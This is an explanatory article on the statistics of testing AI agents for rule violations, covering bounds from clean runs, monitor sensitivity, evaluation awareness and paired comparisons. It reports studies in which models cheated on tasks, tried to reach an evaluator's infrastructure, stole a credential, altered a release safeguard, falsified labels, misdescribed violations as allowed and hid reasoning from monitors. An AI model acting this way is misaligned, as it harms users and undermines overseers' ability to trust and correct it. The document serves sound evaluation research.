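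The Decoder gives the rate for each model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs, 475 per model. AISI found the cases with an LLM monitor, which it checked against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may have missed some, AISI treats its results as lower limits. The last column shows what the rates would be if the monitor caught 80% of the runs that involved cheating and raised no false alarms. The 80% is only an illustration.

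| Model | Runs with detected cheating | If the monitor caught 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 9.7% |

The monitor's sensitivity may also differ between models, which makes the ranking uncertain. If it caught all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating but only 62% of Mythos Preview's, the two models would have the same true rate of cheating. Checking the monitor against examples found by hand may also overstate its sensitivity to well-hidden cheating, because those examples leave out any cheating that people overlooked.

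One run in the study gave the model an unplanned opportunity to commit a violation. A configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model went as far as using an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. A security alert revealed the attempt, which did no damage.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Even when they mentioned an attempt, they often said it was allowed. The reasoning they wrote during the task wasn't a reliable way to detect cheating either. Models often left the cheating out, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

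A clean result based on self-report is very weak evidence, because an agent that believes an action is allowed may never report it. The sensitivity of self-report is close to zero for violations of that kind, so 500 runs in which the agent reports nothing put almost no limit on their rate. If agents instead admitted a random half of all their violations, the evaluator could correct for the missing reports by doubling the upper bound on the violation rate.

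The wording of a question can change whether a model admits to a violation. When Anthropic paused the Opus 4.7 transcript and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model said every time that its actions were not permitted. Follow-up questions like these may therefore reveal more violations, but they might also lead an agent to say it broke a rule when it hadn't. An evaluator should first test them on runs with planted violations and on runs known to contain none.

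## Does a clean result carry over to other tasks and to real use?

An upper bound applies only to the population of runs that the evaluator sampled. The coding agent's 500 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.6% on its violation rate when it fixes bugs in one sandbox, with one prompt and one set of tools. If its owner then has it install software with an administrator's password, those runs are consistent with any violation rate from 0% to 100% in the new job. More runs of the same test wouldn't narrow that range.

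To say anything about real use, the owner needs an assumption that links it to the test. Suppose 90% of the owner's tasks are like those in the test, and the other 10% are of a kind that the test left out. The violation rate in use is then

0.9 × rate on tested kinds + 0.1 × rate on untested kinds.

The test limits the violation rate on the tested tasks to 0.6% but sets no limit for the untested tasks, which make up 10% of real use. The upper bound for real use is therefore 10.5% (0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 100%). Ten times as many clean runs would lower it only to 10.05%. If the owner assumes that the untested tasks are at most ten times as risky as the tested ones, the bound falls to 1.1%. Most of that improvement comes from the assumption, which the test doesn't check.

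A milder problem arises when the test includes every kind of task but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 450 of the 500 runs were routine repairs and 50 were upgrades, but half of real use is upgrades. In the worst case that fits the log, all the risk lies in the upgrades, where 50 clean runs only rule out rates above 5.8%. Because upgrades make up half of real use, the overall bound is half of that, 2.9%.

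### OpenAI's scope test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a clean result in a new test of agents facing difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%.

OpenAI developed the test after the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag exercises, and planted a second flag in a service in the surrounding test system. Breaking into that service takes about as much effort as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems, so an agent that keeps failing at its assigned problem has a reason to try. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra made no substantial attacks and solved the assigned problem legitimately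 in 1.3% of runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks serve as a positive control, which makes Astra's zero more informative than a zero on its own.

OpenAI has published three different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol without explaining the differences. The announcement gives 48.2%, the system card 55.4%, and a rerun with a slightly updated version of the test 59.6%. A note to the announcement's results calls its scores "the maximum at any effort". Lower is better on this measure, so "maximum" could mean either the highest rate or the lowest. If it means the lowest, Astra's 0.0% in the announcement would apply only to the effort level at which it did best. The system card is clearer, and Astra again made no attempts in the rerun.

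The card's account of the test gives percentages but not the number of runs, so the exact bound is unknown, although the percentages imply a minimum number of runs. In the same test, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. That figure requires at least 401 runs, because even a single case in fewer runs would round to a higher percentage. If Astra's zero attacks come from the same runs, the upper bound on its attack rate is at most 0.74%. However, the 0.2% may combine several levels of reasoning effort. The 1.3% of problems solved at the highest effort could come from as few as 75 runs, which would give a bound of 3.9%.

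Both figures rest on the assumption that the runs are independent. If Astra's behaviour depended entirely on which of the test's two planted services it faced, the bound for services in general would be 78%.

### How the test relates to training

If a developer trains a model on situations like those in a test, a clean result would show that the model had learned those situations, but might reveal little about how it behaves in others. OpenAI said in its 9 September 2026 additions to the card that it had not built training environments with planted targets to prepare Astra for this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the test measures whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar opportunity for such behaviour.

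The clean result is therefore some evidence that Astra's restraint extends beyond its training tasks. The evidence is narrow, as the revised card notes, because the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published at launch, described Astra as stronger at staying within its authorised scope. The corresponding passage in the card now also refers readers to how evaluation awareness limits the results.

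Two other tests in the card show that a zero in one situation may not carry over to a similar one. OpenAI built both after Astra's training had finished, and both begin just after the agent has met an obstacle. In one, a second model has refused permission for a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the environment has given a warning, such as an error message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These situations were mostly low-stakes.

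A change of prompt can have the same effect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Those runs put an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is eleven times the bound. The bound applies only to runs with the explanation, so the second result doesn't contradict it.

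Session length matters too. OpenAI also sells "dots", agents based on Astra that stay on continuously and handle one task after another. In one test, a dot received a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task in the same environment, and the scope of its authority often changed without an explicit announcement. OpenAI's graders flagged moderate scope violations in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% with ten. They found no severe violations at either length. A clean result from single-task runs would be a poor guide to how often moderate violations occur in such sessions.

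### AISI's simulated challenges

AISI tested Astra before its release in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated every tool response, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly.

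The second result could easily have come out clean in a smaller test. If the true rate is 0.4%, a test of 100 runs has a 67% chance of showing no violations. Even with 500 runs, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.3%.

AISI's report of 28 September gives a higher rate, 29.2%, for completed attacks on out-of-scope software. Chance can't explain the difference from 12.0%, because a true rate of 29.2% would produce about 146 attacks in 499 runs, and there were only 60. The definition can't explain it either, since counting only completed attacks should lower the rate. The two sets of runs must therefore have differed in some other way, such as the exercises, the instructions or the version of the model. Help Net Security's account of the September report doesn't give the number of runs or a reason for the difference.

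| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted service (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Getting round a refused command (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round a warning (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking out-of-scope targets, internet not mentioned (AISI) | not given | 12.0% |
| Attacking out-of-scope targets, internet excluded (AISI) | not given | 0.4% |
| Completing an attack on out-of-scope software (AISI, 28 September) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

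Astra looks far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests but more dangerous in AISI's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varies widely across tests. Its 12.6% in AISI's study of cheating is about twice the rate in the last row and less than a quarter of the rate in the first.

These results are compatible because each describes a different population of runs. In OpenAI's scope test, the forbidden target was part of the test system itself, and attacking it was clearly cheating. In AISI's simulation, the targets were outside software projects, and some of the instructions left the status of the internet open. Astra could also ask for permission there, and did so 81% of the time. It went ahead after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time.

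Skill may explain part of the reversed ranking. An attack on a software project takes many steps, including deceiving the people who maintain it. A more capable model will complete more such attacks than a weaker one, even if both are equally willing to start them, so the percentages for completed attacks don't measure willingness alone.

The overall rate in real use depends on how often such situations occur, as with Anthropic's exercise that had no solution within the rules. Neither OpenAI nor AISI estimates that frequency.

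A new version of a model is also a new population. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over a well-defended simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6. That test measured skill, not restraint, but it shows that the newer model differs considerably from GPT-6 Astra, the one in the table. Applying any of GPT-6 Astra's bounds to the newer model would also require assuming that the two treat restrictions alike.

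### When the agent suspects a test

A test with the right tasks can still mislead if the agent recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In 41.1% of samples from Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days.

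If an agent is aware of the test in a share a of its runs, the observed violation rate is a mixture:

observed rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware.

If an agent always behaves when it is aware of being tested, its aware runs add no violations to the count. If it never suspects a test in real use, only its unaware runs are evidence about its behaviour there. The table applies the formula for zero violations to the unaware runs among the coding agent's 500.

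| Share of runs in which the agent is aware | Unaware runs | Upper bound on violation rate when unaware |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0.60% |
| 41.1% | 294 | 1.0% |
| 50.6% | 247 | 1.2% |
| 82.2% | 89 | 3.3% |
| 99% | 5 | 45% |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

At the rates that Apollo measured, the correction at most doubles the bound. But those rates count only awareness that the model put into words. If Astra stated its suspicion in half of the runs in which it had one, a measured rate of 41.1% would mean that it was aware in 82.2% of all runs. If that share was 41.1% instead of half, Astra would have been aware in every run, and a clean result would set no limit on how it behaves when unaware.

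There are good reasons to think that Astra sometimes notices it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that this reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less informative about what the model is doing. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that Astra can solve maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning down, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Noticing that a task looks artificial probably takes less thought than solving those problems.

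In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted service from the scope test. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its written reasoning, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. Some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts contained no written reasoning, so a count of stated awareness would miss any awareness in those runs.

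An agent's remarks about being tested can also overstate the problem, because it may mention a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI uses another language model to classify the written reasoning as one or the other. It acknowledges that this classification is a matter of interpretation and doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

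Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent behave better, either. In the scope test, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap was constructed, yet it attacked the planted service in more than half of its runs. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 12.0% would overstate how often it would attack real targets. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the real environment as simulated before going out of scope.

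The unaware runs may also be unrepresentative. An agent is more likely to suspect a test when the opportunity to cheat is conspicuous, so the unaware runs may be the ones with the least temptation. In that case, a bound of 1.0% from 294 unaware runs would not apply to an agent that is strongly tempted and suspects nothing, which is often the case the owner wants to know about.

### Replaying real coding tasks

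An evaluator can reduce the gap between test and use by drawing the tasks from real use. Situations then appear roughly as often as they do in practice, so nobody has to guess the proportions. OpenAI did this with tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, using the same software and system prompt as in normal use. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor graded each turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

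Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without approval. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on Astra's rate is about 0.083%.

Astra's flagged turns included several broken restrictions. In one, it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking the user. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed software releases only from a reviewed branch. The requests were ordinary, with no impossible task or planted target, so Astra's result of zero in the scope test doesn't extend to all of its everyday coding work.

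The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. This gives an upper bound of 0.0055% of turns, or about one in 18,000, but only for plans that the monitor would flag. Its sensitivity to a real plan is unknown, because it has only ever raised a severity-4 flag by mistake or on artificial examples.

The comparison between the models also depends on the monitor, which judged misalignment from their written reasoning. Astra's reasoning generally gives a monitor less information. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true rate of severe actions.

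OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real trajectory from pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra may still notice signs that GPT-5.6 Sol misses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model stated such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though this result doesn't rule out unstated awareness.

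The tasks also limit how far the result carries over. They came from OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI cautions that outside customers use its models differently. The earlier turns came from the original conversations, so Astra continued work that other models had begun and never had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier choices.

Each result also covers only one turn of a run. If a coding task took 20 turns and each carried an independent 0.063% risk of a severe flag, the chance of at least one would be about 1.2%.

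## What does random assignment add?

To find out whether a restriction's wording or access to a particular tool changes the violation rate, an evaluator has to compare runs that differ only in that respect. In AISI's simulation, Astra had a lower attack rate when the instructions excluded the internet. This is evidence that the instructions lowered the rate only if the two sets of runs were otherwise alike.

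Suppose the coding agent's owner writes a stricter instruction and tries it on real work. If managers choose which tasks get it, they may choose the risky ones, which would make the stricter instruction seem to cause violations. If a coin toss decides for each task, risky tasks are equally likely to get either instruction, even when the risk is of a kind nobody has thought of.

In a test environment, the evaluator can also run every task under both instructions, each time from a fresh start. Differences in task difficulty then can't explain a difference in results, but timing still can. If all the runs with the old instruction take place on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of the instruction. The evaluator can guard against this by tossing a coin for each task to decide which instruction to run first.

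Random assignment also lets researchers judge whether a difference could be due to chance. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) compares two formats for presenting a theory that a language model then turns into a program. It has 16 matched blocks, and one fair coin toss per block decides which half of the block gets which format. The tosses come from public random numbers that nobody could have known when the researchers committed to their plan.

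Sixteen coin tosses can assign the formats in 65,536 ways. If the format made no difference, the results would have been the same under any of these assignments. An analyst can therefore recalculate the difference between formats for every possible assignment and count how many produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The evidence comes from the 16 random choices, rather than from treating the study's 320 model requests as independent. The calculation does require that one request doesn't affect another.

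### Testing pairs of runs

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 tasks under a short instruction ("do not use the internet") and a longer one that also tells the agent what to do when something is missing.

| | Violation under long instruction | No violation under long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Violation under short instruction | 6 tasks | 12 tasks |
| No violation under short instruction | 3 tasks | 179 tasks |

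The violation rate is 9% under the short instruction and 4.5% under the long one. The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the difference:

1. Set aside the 185 tasks with the same outcome under both instructions, because they don't favour either.
2. If the wording makes no difference, each of the other 15 tasks, called discordant pairs, is equally likely to go either way.
3. Calculate the probability that 3 or fewer of 15 fair coin tosses come up heads, which is 576/32,768, or 0.018.

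This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the long instruction if the wording had no effect. Doubling it gives the two-sided p-value, 0.035, which allows for a difference in either direction. A standard test that treated the runs as two unrelated groups of 200 would give 0.073 for the same data.

A one-sided test needs at least five discordant pairs to reach the 5% level. If all the pairs go the same way, the p-value is 1/16 (0.063) with four pairs and 1/32 (0.031) with five. If the short instruction produced violations on 1% of tasks and the long one on none, the evaluator would need 500 tasks to expect five discordant pairs.

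The exact test produces fewer false alarms than the 5% it allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and it never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.035 to 0.021. The mid-p test's false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, but unlike the exact test's, it isn't guaranteed to.

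Both versions assume the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 20 tasks with ten repeats each, the evaluator would need to allow for the design effect.

### Does access to a tool cause violations?

Yu and colleagues used their simulated bank to test whether giving a model tools makes it less safe. They wrote 250 prompts, 50 of each of five kinds, for two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. They ran every prompt three times on each model, once without tools and once in each version of the bank, blocking and non-blocking. That made 1,500 runs, which they call scenarios. They assigned nothing at random, since they ran every prompt in every condition. The outputs were also deterministic.

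| Kind of prompt | Llama, with tools | Mistral, with tools | Mistral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The percentages with tools count attempted or completed prohibited transfers, while the text-only percentages count replies that recommended breaking the rules. Only Llama gave no such replies, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools.

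Because the prompts were identical, they can't explain the rise. But what counted as a violation also differed between the conditions. A model without tools cannot make a prohibited transfer, so its transfer rate had to be 0%. The study does show that Llama refused in words to do what it often did when it had the tools. The comparison would be stronger if the text-only model were asked to write a transfer order for a clerk to carry out, because a violation would then mean the same thing in both conditions.

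The conditions may have differed in more than whether software blocked violations. In the paper's illustrative example, the model proposes two transfers of $1,000 where violations go through, and a single transfer of $2,000 where software blocks them. With the same input and deterministic output, its first proposal should have been the same in both conditions, so something else differed unless the excerpts come from different points in the runs.

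### Does the wording of a prompt change the rate?

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models on 42 scenarios in which a user tries to get protected data out of simulated tools. They varied the end of the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request. The neutral version added nothing, the safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging version told it to call tools proactively. They ran every scenario under every condition, with three runs per configuration, and here too they assigned nothing at random.

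| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call. The safety text lowered this share for all six models.

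DeepSeek also made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, because it used them less. The share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and such runs can't contain a violation. Among runs with at least one call, its violation rate was 86% under the neutral prompt and 78% under the encouraging one. These rates help to explain the result, but comparing them isn't fair, because the prompt changed which runs contained a tool call and the two groups may consist of different scenarios. Pairing and random assignment protect a comparison only if it includes every run.

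Cartagena and Teixeira's main test treated about 252 runs per condition as independent, although each group of three shared a scenario and a prompt. They therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run from each group, about 84 per condition. Of the 16 differences that had been significant in the main test, 13 remained so, including the effect of the safety text on all six models. This removes the repeats, but the remaining runs still come from only 42 scenarios, which adapt the same seven patterns to each of six fields. The test also did not pair runs by scenario, although the same scenarios appeared in every condition, so it was probably less sensitive than a paired test.

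Each condition had only one wording, so the result may not hold for other wordings. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows how much wording can matter. It used three wordings to compare telling a model that it was individually responsible with telling it that responsibility was collective. One measure was how well the model distinguished cases that needed escalating from harmless ones. For GPT-4.1 Mini, individual responsibility improved this by 9.3% with the most emphatic wording, but by only 0.8% and 1.4% with the other two, and both of those smaller effects could have been zero.

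An evaluator who wants to claim that safety instructions in general reduce violations should write many of them and treat them as a sample. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which measures how rules change the behaviour of simulated people, used 26 wordings for each rule. It also randomly assigned the wordings used to describe the characters and their world. Measuring a rule's effect with the intended precision took more wordings for some rules than for others.

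### When one condition has no violations

In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of queues that differed in only one item. Each queue held ten requests, such as deleting old files. The seventh concerned an item that the agent had to leave alone, such as a file under a legal hold. In one version of the queue, the third item was ordinary. In the other, it resembled the seventh, but its restriction had been lifted, so releasing it was correct.

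All 13 models committed more violations after the look-alike. The rate for Nemotron-3.5 rose from 5.5% to 52.9%. Tian and colleagues counted every run, including those in which the agent had not released the look-alike. Counting every run avoids the problem with DeepSeek's tool calls. When they edited the agents' histories to replace the earlier release with a decision to skip the look-alike, the agents became more likely to skip the restricted item too.

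The bootstrap, a common method of calculating intervals, is unreliable for the three models that had no violations in the ordinary version. It redraws the data many times, recalculates the difference each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. Tian and colleagues redrew whole clusters of related runs, of which these models had 48. Because the ordinary version has no violations to redraw, the difference cannot be negative. It is zero only when a redraw misses every cluster that contains a violation. With four such clusters, this happens in 1.5% of redraws, less than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom, so the whole interval lies above zero.

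The paper warns that this lower limit is too optimistic and adds a sign-flip test. If the look-alike had no effect, each cluster's difference would be equally likely to favour either version. When m clusters contain violations and all of them favour the same version, the two-sided p-value is 2/2^m. With four clusters, that is 0.125, which is far from conclusive. The calculation is the same as in the exact McNemar test, with clusters in place of pairs.

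| Model | Violations in 1,536 runs per version | Bootstrap interval, percentage points | Sign-flip p-value | Clusters with violations, implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 and 58 | 0.9 to 7.4 | 0.058 | about 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 and 17 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.0009 | about 11 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 and 4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1225 | 4 |

The 17 violations are stronger evidence of an effect here than the 58, because they are spread over more clusters. For Gemma and Seed-OSS, Tian and colleagues rely instead on repeated experiments, which gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.034.

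The average release rate overstated the risk when an agent faced the same request repeatedly. Qwen3.5-4B released the restricted item in 30% of runs after a look-alike, so ten independent requests would produce at least one release 97% of the time. When the researchers sent the same request in ten fresh sessions, at least one release occurred 45% of the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

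The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Suppose a new instruction halves the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. For separate groups, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is about 3,700 runs per condition.

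| Change in violation rate | Runs per condition | Violations expected in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 34 and 17 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,700 | 37 and 18 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,000 | 37 and 19 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 830 | 8 and 1 |

Detecting a halving of the violation rate takes about 50 violations in total, whatever the starting rate, so more runs are needed when violations are rarer.

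Kaur's smaller numbers for telling these two rates apart apply only if every run is clean, which an evaluator can't plan on.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed when the same tasks tend to cause violations under both conditions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that it cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. For the halved rate, a correlation of 0.3 between a task's two runs would reduce the number from 3,700 to about 2,600. At best, it would fall to about 1,200, if every task with a violation under the new instruction also had one under the old. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give half the correct number if the user simply multiplies their output by one minus the correlation.

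### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

A test with too few runs will usually find no significant difference even if there is one. Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs in which software blocked forbidden calls with runs that had no controls. None of the six models attempted significantly fewer forbidden calls when the blocking was on. The largest gap was 4.5 percentage points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge in their results section that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. Their results therefore don't establish the claim in their introduction that models attempt forbidden calls at the same rate with and without enforcement.

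For a model that makes forbidden calls in about 70% of runs, a gap of 4.5 points with 252 independent runs per condition has a 90% interval of roughly −2 to +11 points, so we cannot rule out a 10-point reduction.

An evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that two rates are practically equal. Before seeing the results, the evaluator must choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. At the 5% level, the rates count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin in both directions. If only an increase would matter, a non-inferiority test checks only that direction.

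Tian and colleagues used non-inferiority tests to check that training their models to avoid the look-alike error had not damaged other abilities. Three of their results show that testing for non-inferiority is different from testing for a significant difference.

| Model and ability | Loss in percentage points | 95% interval | Margin | Significant loss? | Within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
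| Qwen3.5-4B, following instructions | 0.18 | −2.22 to 2.77 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Same model and ability, second run | 2.40 | −0.37 to 5.18 | 5 | No | No |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, academic knowledge | 2.00 | 0.30 to 3.60 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

A margin of five percentage points is too wide for an agent with a violation rate of 1%, because a nearly sixfold increase would still count as equivalent. With a margin of half a point and a true rate of 1% in both conditions, an equivalence test needs about 6,800 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Showing that two rates are nearly equal can therefore take more runs than showing that one is half the other.

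### Correcting for many comparisons

If an evaluator makes 18 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, there is a 60% chance that at least one will look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. *Mind the GAP* had 18 planned comparisons, three pairs of prompts for each of six models, so each p-value had to be below 0.0028 to count as significant. All 18 were below 0.05, and 16 were also below the stricter limit. The two exceptions compared neutral and tool-encouraging prompts, for Claude (p = 0.007) and Kimi (p = 0.017).

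Holm's method gives the same protection and is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The two largest p-values, Claude's 0.007 and Kimi's 0.017, only have to be below 0.025 and 0.05, so all 18 comparisons pass. Neither method corrects for the repeated runs, which made the original p-values too small.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each test less powerful. With 18 comparisons and the Bonferroni limit, a two-sided test needs about 8,700 runs per condition to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 4,700 for a single comparison. Correction also raises the upper bounds for clean results. If six agents each complete 300 clean runs, the upper bound for each is 0.99%. For 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once, each has to rise to about 1.6%.

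Choosing the largest of several results tends to exaggerate an effect, so comparisons left out of the final table matter too. In their main results, Tian and colleagues report each model at whichever of up to three output settings produced the largest effect. At the one setting all 13 models shared, four showed no clear effect, and Seed-OSS and Qwen3.8 committed no violations in either version. An evaluator can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the setting on one set of tasks and measuring the effect on another. Tian and colleagues did this for Seed-OSS when they repeated the experiment on new queues and obtained a p-value of 0.029.

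## Which designs learn more from the same number of runs?

An evaluator with a budget of 500 runs has to decide which tasks to use, how often to repeat them, and whether to deliberately make violations more likely. If the goal is to bound the average violation rate in use, it is hard to do better than running 500 different tasks once each, with the tasks drawn at random from real use. Other designs are better for studying the riskiest tasks, finding out whether the agent can violate a restriction at all, or estimating rates too low to show up in 500 ordinary runs.

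### More tasks or more repeats

The table shows four ways to allocate 500 runs of the coding agent when every run is clean. The third column uses the effective sample size, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Upper bound at ρ = 0.1 | Upper bound if runs of a task always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.84% | 2.95% |
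| 250 | 2 | 0.66% | 1.19% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

With one run per task, the bound no longer depends on the correlation between repeats, which a clean result can't reveal.

Repeating tasks makes sense when new ones are expensive. If writing a task costs as much as c runs, √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per task give the largest effective sample size for the money. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, that is about nine. For the price of 500 tasks run once each, the evaluator could run 289 tasks nine times each, and the bound would fall from 0.60% to 0.21%. But this gain depends on the assumed correlation. If runs of the same task always agreed, the bound would be 1.03%, worse than with single runs.

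Testing small variations of a task can reveal more than repeating it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

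Running each task once can't show which tasks are risky. When Angell and colleagues took only the most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. To find the risky tasks, an evaluator has to repeat each task, even though this makes the estimate of the average worse.

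Long agent runs make it harder to spread a test over many tasks. A task that takes hours usually needs a working environment with realistic files and services, so evaluators tend to build a few environments and vary the tasks inside them. Adding tasks to these environments doesn't reduce the correlation between runs that share an environment.

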